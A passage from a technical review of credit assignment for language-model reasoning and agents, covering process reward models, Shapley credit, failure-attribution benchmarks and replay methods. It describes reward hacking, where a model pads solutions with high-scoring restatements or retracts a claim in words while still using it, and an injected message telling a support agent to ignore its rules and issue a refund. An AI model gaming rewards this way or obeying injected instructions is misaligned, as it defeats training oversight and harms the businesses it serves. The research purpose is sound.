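Their most informative comparison trained a scorer on the Math-Shepherd solutions in two ways, using the same 7-billion-parameter model each time. On a test of finding the first error, the scorer reached 27.8 out of 100 when trained on the rollout labels and 40.2 when trained by LCA on the final results alone. The best competing method scored 38.1, but LCA did worse than some competing methods on the two hardest of the four problem sets.

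LCA also came close to a scorer trained on human step labels, but in that experiment it had better labels than it normally would. Each solution's label came from the human annotations and recorded whether the solution contained any error, rather than whether its final answer was right. Final answers are less reliable because flawed reasoning can still reach the right one, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such cases break their assumption. The Istanbul trace, for example, ends correctly, so LCA would treat it as free of errors and lower its error estimate at every step, including the false claim.

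The scorer helped modestly in choosing among finished solutions. With 64 solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B, its choices were right 67.8 per cent of the time, against 63.2 per cent for a majority vote. The paper does not use the scorer to train a reasoning model, and warns that a model in training may exploit such a scorer.

### Collecting high-scoring steps

In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reward hacking caused by process reward models comes from the way reinforcement learning adds up future rewards.

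Suppose a scorer rates each step between 0 and 1, and a model writes a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The third step contains an error that makes the answer wrong. The scores add up to 2.9, while a correct solution with four steps at 0.95 gets 3.8. The model can exceed 3.8 without fixing the error by adding steps that restate known facts. Ten such steps at 0.9 each would raise its total to 11.9.

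Adding up ratings of quality causes this harm because every additional acceptable step increases the total reward. The problem does not arise when each score is a change in the probability of success, since a restatement then receives no reward.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum, so the value at any point is the lowest score among the remaining steps. The padded solution above would get 0.2 however many restatements it contained, and the correct one would get 0.95. In tests on three base models, training with summed scores collapsed at the start, while training with the minimum reached about the same reasoning performance as training on checked final answers.

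That result is better evidence about how to use step scores than about whether to use them. Using the minimum made training with the process reward model work, but its finer credit only matched the simpler signal of rewarding checked answers. The best model was trained on both signals, with checked answers supplying a small share of the rewards, and averaged 53.3 per cent over five benchmarks. Checked answers presumably helped because a model can't earn those rewards just by writing steps that score well.

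### A corrected error under the worst-step rule

The rule has an awkward consequence when a model makes a mistake in a trace and then repairs it. Suppose a process reward model judges each sentence of the Istanbul trace on its own and gives the steps the following scores.

| Step | Score | Lowest score from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets out the plan | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2. Claims that the capital is Istanbul | 0.1 | 0.1 |
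| 3. Concludes that the answer would be Europe | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4. Withdraws the claim | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5. Names Ankara and places it in Asia | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6. Answers "Asia" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Scoring whole traces by their worst step would give this one 0.1. It would rank below a trace that reached the wrong answer through steps that each scored 0.4, and no higher than a trace that made the same claim and never withdrew it.

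During training, PURE's definition is more forgiving because it counts only future steps. By step 4, the false claim no longer lowers the score, so a model can still get 0.9 by withdrawing it but will get another low score if it keeps defending it. The definition therefore discourages the original mistake and still encourages correcting it. The sound plan in step 1 also gets 0.1 in this trace, but most traces with the same plan don't contain the claim, so averaging across traces would largely remove the penalty on the plan.

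This depends on scoring each step separately. Under the labels that Jia and colleagues use for reasoning without self-correction, steps 4 to 6 would score as badly as step 2, so retracting a mistake would not improve the model's score. Their proposed extension, which deletes retracted claims before scoring, would restore the incentive to retract mistakes. But it might also let a model escape the penalty by retracting a claim in words while continuing to use it.

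Even a careful worst-step rule penalises harmless mistakes. If the model almost always catches the slip about Istanbul, the change in value is close to zero, but the step still scores 0.1. Setlur and colleagues argued that models may need wrong steps to explore a problem, and a rule that penalises every wrong step could train a model not to try uncertain ideas.

### Shapley credit and shorter traces

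Methods that compare the value before and after each step handle redundant steps poorly, because the first sufficient claim gets all the credit. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates Shapley values. It inserts the steps of a solution in different orders to build alternative chains, and credits each step with its average contribution. It also identifies steps with zero credit, which can be used in training to shorten the reasoning.

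If either of two claims is enough for the answer, a test that removes each claim on its own would mark both as useless, whereas Shapley credit would keep both.

Li and colleagues compared SSVPO with methods that use only the final reward, including GRPO, and with VinePPO and segment-level credit. Across seven benchmarks, they report that SSVPO raised accuracy by up to 11.6 per cent, used up to 18.1 per cent fewer tokens, and improved reasoning efficiency by up to 1.6 times. These are the largest gains observed, so the typical gain was smaller, and the largest gain in accuracy may not have coincided with the largest saving in tokens.

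As with other uses of Shapley values on text, some of the rearranged chains make little sense, such as those that put a withdrawal before the original claim. Cutting steps with zero credit also risks discouraging useful checks. A check that confirms a correct calculation may add nothing to that solution, but the habit of checking may catch a mistake in the next one. Training would have to average over enough solutions with real mistakes to preserve that habit.

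### Credit for an agent's actions

Rollouts are harder to use with agents because the environment has to return to its earlier state each time. Zhang notes that resetting an isolated test environment can take seconds or minutes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate each step's credit from runs they already have.

One approach, the graph-based hindsight method GraphHCA by Zhu and colleagues, compares runs that passed through the same situation. It divides the success rate after an action by the success rate before it. Suppose 20 runs of a shopping task reach the same page of search results and 10 succeed. Eight of the 20 open a particular product, and six of those succeed. The ratio is 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5, so opening the product gets positive credit. But with eight runs, the 0.75 success rate has a standard error of about 0.15. That error alone could move the ratio to anywhere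 between about 1.2 and 1.8. The ratio would be far less certain for an action that only two runs took.

Ignoring uncertainty in credit estimates can harm training. Zhang describes experiments with a training system called RAGEN in which agents trained on the final reward fell into an "echo trap", repeating safe actions such as calling the same tool with the same inputs. RAGEN addresses this by giving less weight to actions whose credit is uncertain. This limits the harm from noisy estimates, but it may also slow learning about rare actions, which have the least data.

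HCAPO, published in March 2026, does not need the same situation to recur. After a run has finished, a language model reads the whole record and describes how each turn might have gone differently. This avoids restarting the environment, but the alternatives are never tested. If the model wrongly predicts that another search would have found the right document, the agent will learn from an event that could not have happened. When the record shows that the run succeeded, the model may also mistake a lucky guess for skill.

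Other papers report clearer gains in efficiency or performance. CARL (2025) trains only on actions where the agent's probabilities were widely spread, on the assumption that these were the critical decisions. It matched full training with 72 per cent fewer updates. SHARP (February 2026) divides credit among cooperating agents using sampled Shapley values. It improved on single-agent systems by 23.7 per cent on average and on other multi-agent systems by 14.1 per cent.

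Neither figure shows that the credited actions caused the successes. An agent can be very unsure between two search queries that work equally well, and CARL would then train on a choice that made no difference. SHARP's reward combines the Shapley term with the overall task result and a separate score for tool use, so its total gain can't be attributed to the Shapley term alone.

### What a higher score shows

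The VinePPO experiments show the risk of inferring causes from benchmark results. On MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, PPO assigned finer credit than GRPO and scored 6.4 percentage points higher, yet on the same model and problems, PPO's critic ranked alternative steps little better than chance. The critic may have helped in another way, for instance by detecting hard questions and hopeless solutions, which reduces noise in the updates.

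GRPO raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 2.3 and 5.2 points, even though it gave every step of a solution the same credit. Since steps don't all contribute equally, the improvement doesn't prove that the credit was right.

There is also a mathematical reason why training can't show what a step contributed. At any point in a trace, we can add the same number to the credit of every possible next step without changing the average update. After step 1 of the Istanbul trace, the false claim has a credit of −0.40 and its alternatives average +0.13. Adding 0.60 to both gives 0.20 and 0.73, which are the success rates. Training with either pair would move the model in the same direction on average, though the second pair would usually produce noisier updates. A benchmark score therefore can't establish whether the false claim did harm, as the first pair implies, or made a small positive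 contribution, as the second implies.

A gain can also come from other changes, because methods with finer credit often use more computation, add a second model, or change the length of the answers and the choice of examples. To test whether the credit itself matters, researchers could shuffle a method's scores among the steps of each trace, keeping their total the same. If training with the shuffled scores produced an equally good model, the gain did not depend on crediting the right steps.

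Zhang checked the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models to see how well they reported such controls. The papers were not a random sample, so the counts apply only to them.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that credits whole traces | 40 |
| A test that removes or changes the credit mechanism | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for all methods | 19 |
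| The extra cost of the credit mechanism, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Nearly all the papers include the obvious comparison, but fewer than half fully match the conditions, and most of the others match them partly. The lack of repeated training is a more serious weakness, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance, and an improvement of one or two points may be no larger than that difference. Seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures how much one trained model's score varies but not how much training runs differ. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated the training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents.

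The papers differ so much in models, tasks and budgets that Zhang dropped an earlier table of reported gains and declined to rank the methods. A fair ranking would need one experiment in which only the credit rule changed and the model, data, optimiser and number of traces stayed the same.

Such an experiment could also show whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation should collect many traces and give each a single advantage, or collect fewer and estimate the value of every step. Zhang found no paper that answers this question systematically, and conjectures that finer credit becomes the better use of computation as traces grow longer. VinePPO's results support finer credit for short mathematics solutions by small models. For agents that run for a hundred turns, finer credit is probably more necessary but also takes more computation to measure.

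## Judgments made by reading a finished record

Training experiments compare thousands of runs, but a developer often has only one failed run and its log. To find out what went wrong, the developer usually reads the log and names the step that looks responsible, or has a language model do so. Researchers call this failure attribution when the system is an agent. It needs only text, so it works even on systems that nobody can run again. Its weakness is that the person or model judging the log has to imagine how the run would have gone if that step had been different.

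### The first error in a mathematical solution

Early step labels came from mathematics. In PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023, annotators stopped at the first incorrect step of each solution. Stopping there loses little information when a solution never corrects itself, because the later steps usually inherit the error.

ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, turned the same idea into a test. It contains 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition problems, and a model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that marks every solution as flawed gets zero. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

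The first error does not reliably identify the cause of a wrong answer when a model can correct its errors. Suppose that in the Istanbul trace the model withdrew its false claim about Istanbul, named Ankara instead, and then wrongly placed Ankara in Europe. The claim about Istanbul would still be the first error, but the later mistake would have caused the wrong answer.

In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the errors in 50 failed agent runs. They found 381, or seven to eight per run, but only one per run was labelled as responsible for the failure. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62 per cent, and 31 per cent persisted to the end. The remaining 7 per cent went uncorrected, but nothing later depended on them.

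One of their examples is a 49-step log in which an airline's agent had to change a booking and, if possible, upgrade it for no more than $200. At step 9 the agent ignored the departure times the customer had asked for, but the next turn produced a suitable flight anyway. At step 13 it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules require one cabin class for the whole reservation. The system then charged business fares for both flights, and the payment failed. The agent tried several payment methods before handing the customer to a human. The annotators chose step 25. Under a first-error rule, they would have chosen step 9, and someone looking for the visible breakdown would have chosen the failed payments.

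### Who&When and the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for failure attribution. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents with different roles share a task. Of these logs, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

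The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. With Z for the result of a failed run, 1 for success and 0 for failure,

decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(the run with step t corrected) = 1

The definition is counterfactual. Step t is corrected and everything before it stays the same, but researchers describe what follows differently. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the system continue from the corrected step. Qi and colleagues instead assume that the rest of the run goes correctly. Taken literally, that assumption brings back the first-error rule, because correcting any mistake would then rescue the run.

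If the agent is actually rerun from a corrected step, it may succeed by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half of the time, and its log contains five early mistakes that make no difference. If each mistake were corrected in turn and the agent rerun once from that point, at least one run would succeed 97 per cent of the time, and under the definition a harmless step would then be to blame. Comparing success rates over many runs would avoid this, but the labels in Who&When come from people reading logs, who have to estimate the effect of a correction without rerunning the agent.

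Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the entire log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a decisive mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

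The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, while the best result for identifying the right step was 14.2 per cent. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, and reading it step by step worked better for finding the step. The agent is much easier to identify because a log may have fifty steps but only a handful of agents.

### Scores in 2026

Qi and colleagues tested newer models as judges on Who&When and on TrajErrBench, their own set of 486 failed runs in customer service and coding. They gave the judges the log and told them that the run had failed, but not what the correct outcome was. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge named exactly the labelled step.

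| Judge | Who&When, algorithm-built teams | Who&When, hand-designed system | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 41.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 20.7 | 52.5 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.1 | 17.2 | 42.8 | 17.4 |
| TrajDebug, using Qwen3-235B | 48.4 | 22.4 | 52.8 | 24.4 |
| *Average steps per run* | *9* | *52* | *29* | *120* |

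The first four rows show the models' results with a simple prompt. Stronger models have come out since, so current figures are probably higher. Averaged over the five judges in the table, accuracy was lowest on the coding runs, which were also by far the longest.

TrajDebug divides the judge's work into stages. It first looks for local errors and keeps only those where it can quote both the mistake and the instruction or observation it contradicts. It then groups repeats of the same error and checks whether the agent repaired it and whether it affected the outcome. Only errors that affected the outcome, or that used up more than half of the run before the agent repaired them, reach the final comparison. In the airline log, this reduced nine errors to four, and TrajDebug chose step 25 from those, as the annotators had.

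TrajDebug does better than a simple prompt on average, but in places the gain is small. On the coding runs, it found the labelled step in 21 of 86 cases, and the same model without it found the step in 15. When Qi and colleagues removed the stage that tracks repairs, the number fell to 14. This supports the idea that repaired errors distract judges, though the evidence comes from few runs.

### Planting an error to get a certain label

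*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, creates failed runs by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, planting an error there and letting the agent continue. The benchmark contains 12,326 of these failed runs, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and covering text, images and video.

A label that identifies a planted error as the cause of a failure has better support than a reader's opinion, because the original run succeeded without the error. The label can still be wrong about a particular run, since the agent might have failed without the error too. If an agent normally fails 20 per cent of the time from a given step, and 80 per cent of the time after the planted error, up to a quarter of the failures after the error would have happened without it.

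Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 1,251 of the text runs. It found the planted step in 33.3 per cent when given the whole log at once and in 63.6 per cent when given the log step by step. Picking a step at random succeeded in 25.7 per cent. On the hand-designed system in the original Who&When, the two procedures scored almost the same, at 18.4 and 19.0 per cent.

Planting the errors probably explains much of this difference. A judge that reads step by step stops before it can see whether the agent repaired an error, so in effect it looks for the first error. When someone plants an error in a run that was going well, the first error is usually also the decisive one. Natural failures contain many errors before the decisive one, and such a judge can stop at one of those instead.

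Planted errors may also be recognisable without any understanding of the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each 30 steps long. GPT-4.1 found the planted step in 58.8 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and o3 in 56.3 per cent. A simple classifier that scored each step separately by its words found it in all 311. A similar classifier found the planted step in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs of another agent.

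The classifier could not compare steps with each other, so it could not have detected, for example, that an agent was about to put down a book it had never found. Xu and Gao do not settle whether the planted text states the mistake plainly or contains traces of how the software produced it.

The text-game runs also contained a cruder clue to where the error was. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, because none was recorded for the rest of the run. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored almost 100 per cent, largely by learning where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, the two models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by 4 and 9.

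This makes the highest scores on *Who&When Pro* hard to interpret. RECAST, Jin and colleagues' method, trains a small network to rank steps using the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model that reads the log. It reached 91.4 per cent on *Who&When Pro* after training on other runs from that benchmark. After training on a different collection, it reached 45.4 per cent on the original Who&When's algorithm-built teams and 33.3 per cent on its hand-designed system. Some of the drop may be due to the change of training data, and some to losing the clues that planted errors leave.

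A third benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural errors. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that saw one turn at a time each found 82 of the 163 errors. The classifier found 66 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only 20 per cent of the natural ones, compared with 55 per cent. A single score for the whole benchmark would have hidden this difference, though part of it may be due to the two kinds of error coming largely from different tasks.

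### How far annotators agree

For natural failures, the labels can be no better than the people who made them. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In TrajErrBench, three annotators labelled each run, and the final label was the step that at least two of them chose. Kappa was 0.91 for the customer service runs. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and dropped 24 because no two annotators had picked the same step. Kappa was 0.67 on the remaining 86, so it would have been lower on the full set.

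Agreement was even lower on the smaller judgments behind such labels, at 0.54 on whether a step contained an error and 0.38 on what happened to the error later. The estimate that agents repaired 62 per cent of errors is therefore only rough.

The annotators of TrajErrBench also saw suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 before choosing a label. These models had the full task specification and details of the failure, such as the tests that the agent's code had not passed. GPT-5.4's suggestion matched the final label in 56 per cent of the coding runs, compared with 10.5 per cent when it judged a shortened log without those details. The suggestions may have influenced the annotators, which would explain part of this gap. The rest suggests that a judge does much better when it has information about the correct result. Developers often have that information, so the benchmark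 scores may understate how useful a judge would be to them.

People agree more on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* classifies failures on software tasks by cause, such as the agent's own error or a defect in the task, and reports a kappa of 0.929 between human annotators. A judge that could run code and tests in an isolated environment reached about 0.83.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that earlier judges did poorly largely because benchmarks accept only one. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, records several annotators' attributions and their reasons. The objection is fair, because single-answer benchmarks give no credit to a judge that names an equally defensible step, but it can't explain all of the poor results. On the coding runs that Qi and colleagues kept, two annotators chose the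 same step 67 per cent of the time, while no judge matched the label in more than 24 per cent. The annotators' extra information probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

### Several errors and errors in successful runs

When annotators find more than one mistake that could explain the failure, the usual rule is to choose the earliest. This rule can conflict with the definition of a decisive step as one whose correction alone would make the task succeed. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong date at step 8 and enters the wrong passenger name at step 15. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the booking useless, so neither step is decisive. Annotators who follow the rule will still choose step 8, and if a developer fixes only that step, the task will fail again.

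Annotators who can label a set of steps do not have to choose just one. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every step that contributed to the failure. A search that finds nothing counts as normal exploration, but if the agent repeats the same query after the same poor result, every repetition counts as a contributing step. Labelling all of these steps gives a fuller account of what went wrong, but it does not show which steps would have to change for the run to succeed.

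People who read only failed runs can also mistake a common step for a cause. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, such as poor verification of results, and labels whole runs rather than single steps. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) cite MAST's finding that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. If agents skip a check in 60 per cent of failed runs and 55 per cent of successful ones, a judge who reads only failures will blame the missing check more than half of the time, although agents skip it almost as often when they succeed.

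Pakhomov and Nijkamp met a similar problem in their own data. They studied how harmful instructions reach agents in a collection of simulated attacks, and found that 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks arrived through the responses of an online service. But 84.6 per cent of the test tasks they had classified delivered the attack that way, so the figure reflected the benchmark's design rather than a weakness in how agents treat such responses.

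### From a plausible step to a cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that a label assigned by reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it. A stronger judge would still face this limit when the log omits part of the agent's situation, as in the example of the server that needed either a restart or a wait. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, labels errors "unrecoverable" if the researchers never saw an agent recover from them, but it states that recovery may have been possible.

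Readers may also notice the damage later than it occurred. In TrajErrBench, the labelled step often falls in the middle of the run or later. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured 47 coding runs by continuing them from many points, and found that the decisive step came at a median of 28 per cent of the way through. The two sets contain different runs, so this is only weak evidence that reading and rerunning would identify different steps in the same log.

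A judge can still narrow the search quickly. On one set of 85 multi-agent logs, RECAST ranked the labelled step first in 36 per cent of cases and in its top five in 78 per cent. But the logs were short enough that a single random guess was right about 13 per cent of the time, and five different random guesses could have found the step in up to 60 per cent of cases.

A diagnosis can help an agent even if nobody has confirmed the cause. Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's diagnoses into advice and let GLM-5.1, the model driving the agent, retry its failed tasks. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78 to 89 per cent. Advice based on a simple prompt asking for the critical error raised it to 87 per cent, and general reflection on the failure raised it to 85. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on TrajDebug's better accuracy. Some of it may have come from the second attempt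 alone, which the experiment did not test separately.

In the airline log, step 25 is a convincing candidate because it broke a written rule and led to the failed payments. Qi and colleagues reason that without it the agent could have cleanly declined the full upgrade or accepted it despite the cost. But the agent had already made an arithmetic mistake and might have proposed something else that the rules forbid. To find out, someone would have to restore the booking and the conversation to their state after step 24, correct the offer, and let the agent continue.

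## Replaying agent runs to test a suspected cause

Replay applies resampling, a method used on reasoning traces, to agents. A researcher restores the agent and its environment to a point before the suspected step, changes that step, and lets the agent continue. This is harder than regenerating text because the researcher also has to undo whatever the agent did to files, databases and accounts.

### How a replay works

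In the airline log, a replay would test the forbidden upgrade offer at step 25 as follows:

1. Restore the booking system and the conversation to their state after step 24.
2. Replace the offer with one that follows the rules.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, and grade the result. Do this several times, because the agent's choices vary at random.
4. Do the same with the original offer left in place, as a control.
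5. Subtract the control's success rate from the success rate with the change.

The first step is commonly done in one of two ways. The software can load a snapshot of the environment saved during the run, or it can start from a fresh environment and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen point. *VERSE* (2026) uses the second method for coding agents. Each replay begins in a new container, an isolated copy of the project and its software, and a repair counts only if a second replay also succeeds. The second replay removes some lucky results. But an agent that succeeds half of the time without any change would still pass both replays a quarter of the time, so a control is needed to show how often that happens.

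Some failures have no responsible step. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from successive points in a run with the chance of failure from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small open models, 13 contained a point where failure became more likely. In five, failure was already likely at the start, so the problem was the agent's ability to do the task. The other seven gave unstable results.

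### Finding the last chance to avoid a failure

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the agent decides to do it in the step before.

The software offers five interventions. It can resample a step's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on. To find the responsible step, it resamples each step's action in turn, lets the agent continue many times, and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs.

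Suppose the agent decides to give the refund in 60 per cent of runs, and always goes through with it once it has decided.

| Step redrawn | New runs that end in a refund | Change from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| 2. Decides to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| 3. Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The harmless lookup in step 1 seems to matter as much as the decision in step 2, because redrawing step 1 makes the agent regenerate every later step, including the decision. Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 2, the last step where a redraw could have prevented the refund.

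Redrawing a step measures the value just before it, in the sense used for reasoning traces. The rule therefore picks the last step where redrawing gives a measurable chance of a good outcome, which may not be the step where that chance fell most. Suppose the chance falls from 90 to 5 per cent at step 10, and from 5 per cent to zero at step 30. With 20 runs per step, the rule would choose step 10, because a 5 per cent chance would usually be too small to detect. With several hundred runs, it would choose step 30, even though the chance fell much more at step 10.

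Testing one step at a time also doesn't work when two steps cause a failure only in combination. In these cases, the software estimates Shapley values. It keeps some steps as they were, redraws the rest, and averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure over many random orderings of the steps.

Shah checked both methods on small artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the rule correctly identified that step. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third, which add up to nearly the exact total of 0.91. These figures are consistent with each of the two steps going wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. Both would then go wrong in 9 per cent of new runs, compared with 100 per cent in the actual case,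 a difference of 0.91. Redrawing single steps would give the first an effect of 0.91, because the second is redrawn with it, and the second an effect of 0.70. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

The tests support the arithmetic, but they don't show that the method can find causes in runs by real agents, which may have dozens of steps with small effects. The demonstrations also used imitation tools, and Shah excludes real tools with lasting side effects from the method's scope.

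### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to benchmark models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A diagnosing model receives the whole run and is told that it failed, but not why. It then names one step and an action to replace it. The software rebuilds the state before that step by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the record exactly. It then carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five separate times without further help.

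The control repeats the agent's own action at the same step, also followed by five continuations. The score is the difference in success rates:

causal repair = success with the replacement − success with the original action

To exclude failures that would disappear on a second try, Canale and Soulis kept only runs where the agent failed at least two of three new attempts and succeeded at most once in five when it continued from its own first irreversible action. This left 62 runs, with an average of 66 steps.

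When the software picked steps at random and repeated the original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time, so without a control, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Measured against the control, the random choice scored −0.6 points.

Thirteen models scored between 32.3 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 51.3 (Grok 4.7). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and raising it increased Claude Haiku 5.5's score to 47.4. It is clearer that current models could name a working repair for roughly half of these persistent failures.

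One 44-step run shows how much the choice of action matters. The agent had failed to send the customer a complete email about late-delivery compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. All five continuations succeeded for seven of these models, and four of five succeeded for the other two, compared with one of five in the control. Two models instead looked up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none in the control. When Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

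Five continuations are too few to settle a single case, though. If three of ten runs succeed and the replacement makes no difference, there is still a one-in-six chance that all three successes fall in the same group of five. The benchmark can average over 62 failures, but a developer with one failed run would need many more replays to be confident.

A second part of the benchmark tested whether models could prevent failures. A supervising model watched each run, saw every irreversible action before the agent took it, and could replace one of them. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs but 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It tended to intervene early, often by making the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between the two.

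### A repair point may not be the original cause

A successful repair shows that the run could still be saved from the chosen step, but not that the failure began there. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could issuing the correct refund at step 40. Their benchmark gives full credit for either. To prevent the same mistake in future, a developer would need to know about step 5, because correcting the refund at step 40 leaves the agent just as likely to skip the policy next time.

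Conversely, when a run contains two independent mistakes, such as a flight booking with both the wrong date and the wrong passenger name, an accurate diagnosis of only one gets no credit. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these may contain two independent mistakes.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, also found that any of several changes could repair the same failed task. When they reviewed 29 failures from the Who&When benchmark, they considered the label of the decisive step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in turn, and each plan had its own point of failure. Such runs may have no single responsible step, however good the evidence.

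### What the replay changes

The conclusion a successful replay supports also depends on how much the change helps the agent. A replacement action that issues the correct refund completes part of the task. A written hint could help even more, so Canale and Soulis remove or shorten free text in replacement actions to keep diagnosing models from passing instructions to the agent.

DoVer works on teams of agents directed by an orchestrator, an agent that plans the task and instructs the others. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, it suggests what went wrong, edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions, and reruns the team three times from that point. About 18 per cent of the reruns succeeded on two harder sets of general tasks, 28 per cent on an easier set, and 49 per cent on mathematics problems. These figures are not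 adjusted for how often unedited reruns succeed, so they overstate the edits' effect by an unknown amount.

Ma and colleagues count a failed rerun as evidence against a diagnosis only if the agents carried out the edit. In one case, DoVer attributed the failure to an agent not finding a data file and told it to open the file. The agent did so, as it had in the original run, and the task failed again, which ruled out the diagnosis. In another case, DoVer told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. That result was inconclusive, as were the results for 29 to 67 per cent of the diagnoses, depending on the set of tasks. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

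*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the replay to improve the diagnosis. The method proposes an error, tests a repair, and uses any change from failure to success as evidence when identifying the responsible step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the repair as a message inserted into the recorded conversation, and note that the study included neutral messages and repairs at the wrong step as controls. These controls are important because a helpful message might rescue a run at almost any step. On four benchmarks, the method located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model.

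Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a more limited test in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs that researchers can replay. A diagnosing agent proposes up to three suspected steps, changes the input to each so that the error should not recur, and watches only the next three steps. The researchers stop there because later steps add random variation, and because many systems would fail for other reasons even after a good correction. The test can therefore show that a local mistake disappears, but not that the task would have succeeded.

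| Method | What changes | How far the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | A new random draw of the step | To the end, many times |
| ReplayRCA | One replacement action | To the end, five times |
| DoVer | The orchestrator's plan or instruction | To the end, three times |
| REFLECT | A repair message in the conversation | The agent runs again from there |
| TraceElephant | The input to the suspected step | Three steps |

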